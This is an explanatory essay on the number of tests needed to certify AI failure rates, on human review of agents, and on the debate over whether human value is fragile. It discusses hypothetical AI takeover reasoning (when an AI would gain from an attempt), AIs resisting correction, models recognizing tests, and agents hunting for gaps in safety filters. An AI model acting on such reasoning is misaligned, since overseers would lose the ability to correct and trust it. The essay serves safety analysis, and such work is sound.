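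Many test prompts are also variations on a few templates, so they aren't independent tests. If each template produces 25 prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, each prompt is equivalent to about 0.29 of an independent test under Kaur's formula. The 300,000 tests in the table would then require about a million prompts.

A clean test result also applies only to the distribution the tests came from, which may differ from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test sets might still resemble real attacks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that a model may recognize such prompts as tests.

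Aviation engineers met the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that handles ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That allows a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At that rate, a single failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the testing enough. For one experimental program, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

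### Evidence that needs fewer tests

Testers can use fewer samples if they know what kind of failure they are looking for. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a language model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sampled answers from the altered model. They weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it, which yields an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

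The results also show that testing one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. But the method requires a judge that recognizes the harm and an altered model that produces it, so it can't find an error nobody has thought of.

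Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use small tests to forecast failures in large deployments. They measure each test query's probability of producing a bad answer, however small. After a logarithmic transformation, they fit a line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn developers of a problem, but not to certify that a failure rate is below a given limit. The method also assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

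Developers can come closer to the right distribution by replaying real conversations with a new model before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested this on GPT-5.4. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from several models. If a model showed no failures in that many replays, its failure rate on such conversations would be below about 2.3 in a million.

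Skilled attackers can also provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert team finds a serious flaw in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. But few developers measure how often their attackers succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and without that figure nobody can tell how much evidence a failed attempt provides.

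### More precision or a narrower deployment

When a proxy does not meet the requirement, designers can improve it or narrow the deployment. Improvements soon become hard to verify, because halving the tolerable regret quadruples the number of tests needed to measure average error, and raising C from 100 to 10,000 multiplies that number by 100.

More capable models don't automatically meet stricter requirements. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. It measured whether agents behave consistently, cope with small changes and predict their own failures, not whether their utility functions are accurate. For comparison, it cites an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000,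 and a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Narrowing the deployment often reduces the required precision by a larger factor, but the agent then achieves less. Cutting a search from 1,000 candidates to ten raises the share of candidates that may be scored wrongly from 0.00001 to 0.001 and lowers the number of tests needed from 300,000 to 3,000. If true utilities are normally distributed, the best candidate then averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.24, so the agent loses more than half of its possible gain.

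A smaller search space can make it practical to check every option. If the rail yard's engineers lock ten of its 20 switches, 1,024 settings remain, and one person could check them all in about 17 hours. The agent would then have no error to exploit, but it could no longer use any plan that requires moving a locked switch.

Making fewer decisions helps for the same reason. In Butler and Finelli's example, testing would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million years if the software handled one input a day instead of ten a second and each test still took a tenth of a second. Flight software can't run that slowly, but some AI deployments involve only a few important decisions.

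Human review can catch bad choices before they take effect. If reviewers reject nine in ten of the choices that result from wrong scores, and a safe alternative is always available, the proxy can have ten times as many wrong scores as it could without review. Designers can test the reviewers by planting errors. If the reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, designers can conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 10%. Review takes people's time and delays decisions. Reviewers may also miss the errors that matter most, because a proxy trained on human judgements tends to make the same mistakes people do.

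Retesting on the agent's own choices can reduce the number of tests the most, because it makes the agent's behaviour the new reference distribution and so returns C to 1. For an agent that started at C = 1,000,000, the number of tests falls from 30 billion to 30,000. At the junction, a tester who ran the agent with the spiked proxy in a simulator would see a crash on the first try.

Retesting also has drawbacks. The agent has to act, in a simulator or a limited release, before anyone can judge its behaviour, and each round of retraining changes that behaviour and requires new tests. The tests can't reveal better options that the proxy underrates, because the agent never picks them.

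### A chat assistant

Suppose a chat assistant writes 100 drafts of each answer and sends the one its proxy scores highest. C is then at most 100, and a regret of 0.01 per answer allows an average error of 0.001. Certifying that error limit on the base model's drafts would take 3 million clean tests, but judging the answers the assistant sends would take 30,000.

For a chat assistant, an average loss of 0.01 could mean one answer in 100 is worthless. With a million conversations a day, that is 10,000 worthless answers, but most of those users can notice the problem and ask again. Each mistake affects one conversation, and the developer can withdraw or retrain the model. The assistant is therefore close to Christiano's low-stakes case, where average accuracy is enough.

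A utility function that is precise enough for an assistant's ordinary answers can be far too imprecise for answers that could get someone killed. Angell and colleagues point out that a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about once a day when a model handles a million queries a day. If the developer would accept one such failure every 100 days, the rate must be below one in 100 million, and showing this takes 300 million tests without a failure. A separate filter that caught 99% of these failures would reduce that to 3 million tests, and Angell and colleagues' sampling method might reduce it further.

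### An agent with wide permissions

Suppose an office agent can send emails, spend money and change files. It takes 20 steps per task, and at each step it picks from the better-scoring half of the actions that staff might take. C is then about 2^20, or a million, so the table allows an average error of only 0.00001. Checking for an error that small would take 30 billion tests with human judges, which no company could run, so the developers would have to test the agent's own behaviour.

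Suppose also that the agent completes 1,000 tasks between reviews, and its owners accept a 1% chance of a ruinous action in that time. The failure rate must then be below one in 100,000 tasks, or about one in 2 million steps, and confirming that rate takes 300,000 tasks without a ruinous action. At 45 minutes each, those tasks would take the agent 225,000 hours. A thousand copies could finish them in just over nine days, so building realistic test environments and judging the results would cost more than running the agent.

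Reviewing only irreversible actions would make the problem much smaller. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), about 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 tasks of 20 steps would need about 160 approvals instead of 20,000. If reviewers caught nine in ten ruinous actions, 30,000 clean tasks would be enough.

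However, an AI model estimated the 0.8% figure, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. An agent that handles payments and correspondence would probably need more approvals. Many small reversible actions could also add up to something hard to undo.

People supervise agents less closely on harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, twice the rate of new users, but they also interrupted it more often.

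Whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt also matters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that has B attempts at individual stages of a dangerous k-stage task. If the agent has a small probability p of passing each stage, its chance of completing the task is about Bpᵏ when every failure sends it back to the start, and about (Bp)ᵏ/k! when it keeps its progress. For four stages, 100 attempts and p = 0.001, keeping progress makes success about 40,000 times as likely.

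Whether failures erase progress affects how much a test can certify. Suppose testers try each of the four stages ten times and the agent always fails. With 97.5% confidence, its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but over only ten if they erase none. When success is very unlikely, keeping the same limit over 100 times as many attempts requires about three times as many tests in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. Wiping an agent's files and memory after each failure can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, though it also prevents the agent from building on useful work. The guarantee assumes that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

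*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that engineers write down what counts as a failure and the conditions an agent will operate under before they give it more autonomy. It then recommends testing the agent under those conditions with reworded instructions, faulty tools and content designed to trap it. The procedure leaves engineers to decide what failure rate is tolerable at each level of autonomy.

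OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company changed how widely it deployed a model as it learned more. During limited internal use, the model, which was trained for long tasks, failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

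## The dispute over whether human value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky expected the future to be nearly worthless unless it inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. He was worried about errors that nobody would ever correct, because the minds in charge of the future would no longer want to. A chat assistant's bad answers are different, since developers can retrain it.

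### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend but doesn't care whether it really has, so it gives itself the feelings without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. He thought that omitting any one of several values would be this damaging, but he didn't think this was true of every value. *In Praise of Boredom* identifies sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three qualities whose loss would each destroy most of the future's expected value.

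Yudkowsky argued that endless repetition is a mistake only by human standards, so a superintelligent mind need not see it as one. A maximizer explores just enough to find a good option and then sticks to it, whereas people want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve. He didn't ask for the future to resemble the present, and said he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand. But he considered the wish for such a future to be a human value too, which most possible minds would not share.

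The loss in these examples depends on how values combine. When the content recommender's proxy omitted two of four attributes, the loss was 29%, because true utility was the sum of the four. If true utility were their product, the same omission would lose everything. Yudkowsky's examples are closer to a product, since he thinks that novelty is worth little if nobody is conscious, and that consciousness is worth little if every moment is the same.

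Yudkowsky's essay doesn't describe how anyone will build an AI or estimate how likely a value is to go missing. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, pointed out that it also doesn't claim that engineers will build a utility maximizer. He noticed a gap in the argument too, since a future that nobody optimizes for human values could still contain some of what people value. To fill the gap, he suggested that a world people would find acceptable takes resources, and that most other goals are better served by using those resources elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent drives omitted attributes to their minimum values for the same reason.

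### Grace's doubts

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned the argument in 2019. Yudkowsky's examples describe mistakes a person might make when writing down human values from memory. She thought a hundred people working that way for a hundred years might still come quite close, and a machine-learning system trained on many examples of human flourishing might come closer. She compared leaving consciousness out of a description of value to leaving the nostrils out of a description of a face, which systems trained on pictures of faces rarely do.

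Grace (2022) developed the point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, arguing that Yudkowsky had shown what happens when one component of value falls to zero, which implies little about smaller errors. The problem of splitting a resource between two equally important uses supports her, since a slightly wrong weight lost almost no value there and a weight of zero lost all of it. Grace also said she could not describe a slight error in a utility function that would be disastrous. Such an error might be a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy, and it is not obvious that either would be disastrous.

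One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces typical faces, while a maximizer looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers search directly for the image that most strongly activates part of a recognition network, they often get noise and meaningless patterns. The generator's success is therefore evidence that its average error is low, but a low average error does not limit the error on the option a strong optimizer would choose.

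Grace's other doubt was about time. If an AI takes over the world suddenly, any error in its values may become permanent. But if AI systems gradually become a large part of the economy and people can still modify them, the outcome depends on how fast people correct the errors compared with how fast the systems gain influence. She noted that corporations, political processes and some individuals already have goals that conflict with broad human values, and that laws and social pressure partly restrain them.

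How much error remains in AI systems' goals when they take over most decisions depends on how fast they gain control and how fast people correct the error. Suppose the systems control 1% of important decisions and their share doubles every year, so that they control nearly all of them after about 6.6 years. If people halve the error every two years, a tenth of it remains by then. If they halve it every six months, only a ten-thousandth remains. Both cases assume that people can recognize the errors and that the systems don't resist correction.

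### Fragile to what?

Turner thought that Grace and her critics were arguing about an incomplete question. In his view, fragility measures how sensitive the outcome is, by human standards, to a disturbance in the motives of whoever is shaping it. The question can't be answered without specifying both the disturbance and the process that turns motives into outcomes. Changing a maximizer's utility function is a different case from giving the same flawed function to a quantilizer, or from changing the training of an agent that learns about human values.

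John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, preferred to leave out the process and ask under which measure of distance value is fragile. Two sets of values that are close together in a neural network's representation may be disastrously different from a person's point of view. He added that nobody knows which measure is relevant, and that value is certainly fragile under many mathematically simple measures.

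The railway junction example supports both of them. Which proxy looks dangerous depends on the choice of distance, and a quantilizer using the spiked proxy causes far fewer crashes than a maximizer using it. In their discussion, Turner and Wentworth largely agreed on how to frame the question: when does the reachable outcome that maximizes the proxy also come close to maximizing the true utility?

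Wentworth also disagreed with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who expected learned concepts to match human ones fairly well given rich enough data. Shah was making a prediction, but Wentworth wanted a way to verify the match, as an engineer would verify a design before building the world's largest bridge. Both positions are compatible with the theorems of Cross and colleagues, which rule out certain guarantees but don't show that disaster is likely.

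### Generalization or approximation?

In the written dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth argues that failures of this kind come from bad generalization rather than approximation. In his view, a utility function can be slightly wrong without doing much harm if it is "approximately-correct everywhere", but it is dangerous if it fits well in one region and is far off in another.

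The 2ε bound proves the first half of this, and the thin spike illustrates the second. Wentworth also allows larger errors on options that score very low under both functions. That is correct too, as long as the error on each bad option is smaller than that option's shortfall from the best one.

The other speaker in the dialogue offers a counterexample from when he was 20, when he decided to maximize the number of pages he read each day and drifted towards light books that were quick to read. He saw this as a poor approximation, not a failure to generalize, because light books are hardly exotic. By the 2ε bound, a large loss means that the measure was badly wrong about some books, but those books need not be unfamiliar. The measure failed to generalize if he chose it while reading only serious books, but if he was already reading light ones, it was wrong about a familiar kind of book. The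 signallers' record also included the crash at the junction, at a rate of one in 10,000. Rare cases can therefore do as much damage as new ones, and "generalization" has to cover both.

Whether a utility function is "a little off" also depends on the scale used to measure the error. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, an error that was small compared with the largest reward still led the agent to the worst policy available.

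Wentworth expects human ratings to be far off in many situations. Someone may spend 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in line, yet the lines may make up only 30% of their memory of it, so a rating given afterwards is a poor guide to how the day felt. The other speaker wonders whether a trillion varied examples of happiness would specify every aspect that matters. Wentworth thinks an AI would probably learn a human-like concept of happiness, and that an AI that aimed at that concept might turn out all right. But he expects training on ratings to produce an AI that aims at the rating process instead. His pessimism therefore rests mainly on this prediction about training, and less on the fragility of the concept.

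### How much optimization separates similar values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several claims that people combine under the name "value fragility". One is that a future optimized very hard for one agent's values will be worth little to an agent whose values are slightly different. Another is that small psychological differences lead to different values even after careful reflection. A third is that real agents will optimize hard enough for slight differences to matter. Either of the first two could be true without the other. If many different people would reach the same values on reflection, for example, a future optimized for one person's reflective values would also be good by the others', even if the first claim is true.

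Even a modest effort to make paperclips produces little that people want, so the goal of making paperclips diverges from human values under mild optimization. But Carlsmith notes that these values differ greatly to begin with. An AI with slightly odd concepts of helpfulness and honesty might behave much like one with the normal concepts until it optimized very hard or faced very unusual options.

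In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith gives the best general argument he has found that human value is fragile. A correct utility function and a similar but wrong one may be correlated over a limited set of options. A strong optimizer searches a much larger set, where the correlation breaks down, so the option that scores highest on the wrong function scores no better on the correct one than an option picked at random. Carlsmith says the argument needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

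The tail of the error is part of that account. If the error is independent of true utility and has a heavy enough tail, selecting ever higher scores returns true utility to its average, but if the two are independent and normally distributed, it keeps raising true utility. The argument therefore holds for some errors but not others, and we can't tell which kind we have from the word "similar" alone.

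The argument does not apply to some value systems. An agent that wants at least one paperclip can stop after making it, and someone who cares only about preventing suffering may be content with a universe of paperclips or rocks. Carlsmith also thinks a little concern for others could benefit them greatly. Suppose an AI gives human goals a weight of 1% when it divides up resources. If its utility is logarithmic in what each side receives, people get 1% of the resources, which could be an enormous amount, but they get nothing if returns never diminish.

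Fragility also affects whether an AI would try to take over. If an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and a human-run future at 0.99, it gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 99%. If fragility lowers the value of a human-run future to 0.01, any chance above 1% is enough. But Carlsmith points out that when a takeover is nearly certain to succeed, an AI could have reason to attempt it for the last 1% of value, so the usual argument that AI will take over doesn't depend on fragility.

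### The same argument between humans

The general argument could apply to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences with no contact with reality, both of which Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. People who want to maximize happiness agree about many ordinary cases with people who want only to minimize suffering, but at the extreme the first group wants a universe full of bliss and the second would settle for an empty one. As a current example, Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs.

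Carlsmith thinks this reasoning leads towards trusting nobody except oneself, and eventually only one's present self, since values change over time. He doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would create a future far better than paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him about people has to explain what makes AI different. He offers one possible answer himself, which is that AIs differ from us psychologically much more than we differ from each other.

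Grace draws a hopeful conclusion from the same disagreements. If human values cover a region of possible values, a future run by an AI whose values fall inside that region is no worse in expectation than one run by other people. This reassures only people who would be fairly content with other people running the future.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By Hanson's account, the book argues that we can't predict what a mind will want outside the conditions that shaped it, and that few possible minds feel joy or embody anything of value. He replies that the same argument would count against any descendants who change through culture or natural selection. He also suspects that joy is common, and that people may have a long time to observe and reward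 AIs' behaviour.

A comment under the review compares this to car design. Most ways of joining pieces of iron don't make an engine, but engineers can still change an engine without ruining it because they choose their changes. Similarly, people who love fun can deliberately create others who love it too. This is a fair reply for changes that people guide by their values, but it is weaker for cultural change that nobody chooses, which was part of Hanson's point.

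### How human-like a safe AI has to be

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) accepts much of the pessimists' case. He grants that optimizing very hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world, and that current training methods probably can't get such goals exactly right. But he thinks developers should aim for a "corrigible" AI, which follows instructions and doesn't resist being corrected or shut down, rather than what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign", an AI they could trust to run the universe without correction.

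Carlsmith believes corrigibility can tolerate more error. Imagine one AI that refuses to lie because it values honesty, and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that agrees with honesty throughout training. The second AI is safe as long as the two concepts also agree on the dangerous choices it actually faces. A rule against lying works more like a filter on actions than a quantity to maximize. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing pictures of cats, which takes a less accurate concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible.

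The comparison holds only if the rest of the agent isn't looking for gaps in the filter. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one dishonest plan in 1,000. An agent that tries 1,000 independent dishonest plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter. Carlsmith calls this danger the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. To address it, he relies partly on limiting what the AI can do, and he is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with research on safer designs.

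He says he has seen arguments that value is fragile but no comparable argument that corrigibility is. Such an argument would have to show that slightly different rules for choosing actions that produce identical results in training would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. Even so, he calls relying on superhuman AIs with strange motives extremely dangerous and wants developers to find an alternative.

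### The pessimists' replies

Yudkowsky no longer puts much weight on the near misses in his 2009 essay. In a 2025 remark that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too crude to produce an AI with every human value except music and freedom. He expects training to get parts of the utility function roughly right on the training data, but he expects the outcomes that maximize those parts elsewhere to be very different from what the designers hoped. If so, Grace is right that learned values won't be like a face missing only its nose, but this gives little reassurance about the outcomes.

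*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, says that a superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that this would be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because greater intelligence gives it more options. Carlsmith answers that developers may be able to raise an AI's abilities in steps and test it at each level before it has any opportunity to do serious harm. He also thinks the good behaviour of existing AIs in new situations should count as evidence, just as their bad behaviour does.

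In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the case for risk avoids them. They think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The disagreement about correction continues in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's Rob Bensinger says that present alignment work is relevant but insufficient. The philosopher William MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident of that, when future work could have help from advanced AI and extra time from restricting what AIs can do. Another participant asks in response why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient.

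### What the mathematics settles

If the error in a utility function is small on every option compared with what the agent can gain or lose, the loss is small too, however hard the agent optimizes. It is therefore false that any error loses everything. But a close match on ordinary cases is not enough to keep the loss small, because overrating even one rare option can lead a maximizer to choose it. The loss from leaving out a value can range from nothing to everything, depending on how that value combines with the others and how low it can fall.

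No theorem establishes which errors training will produce. Grace expects many slight misjudgements, and Yudkowsky expects large errors wherever the training data gave no guidance. Experiments that put trained models in unfamiliar situations can test these expectations for existing systems, but a more capable system may have options that no experiment included.

The mathematics helps even less with the disputes about power and correction. A regret bound takes the agent's options as given, so we can't use it to predict whether one AI will gain control of the world or many will share it with people who can still change them. We also can't use it to predict whether people will notice errors in time, or whether an AI will let them correct those errors. Two people could accept every bound and still disagree about the danger, because one expects decades of gradual correction and the other expects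 only one chance to get it right.
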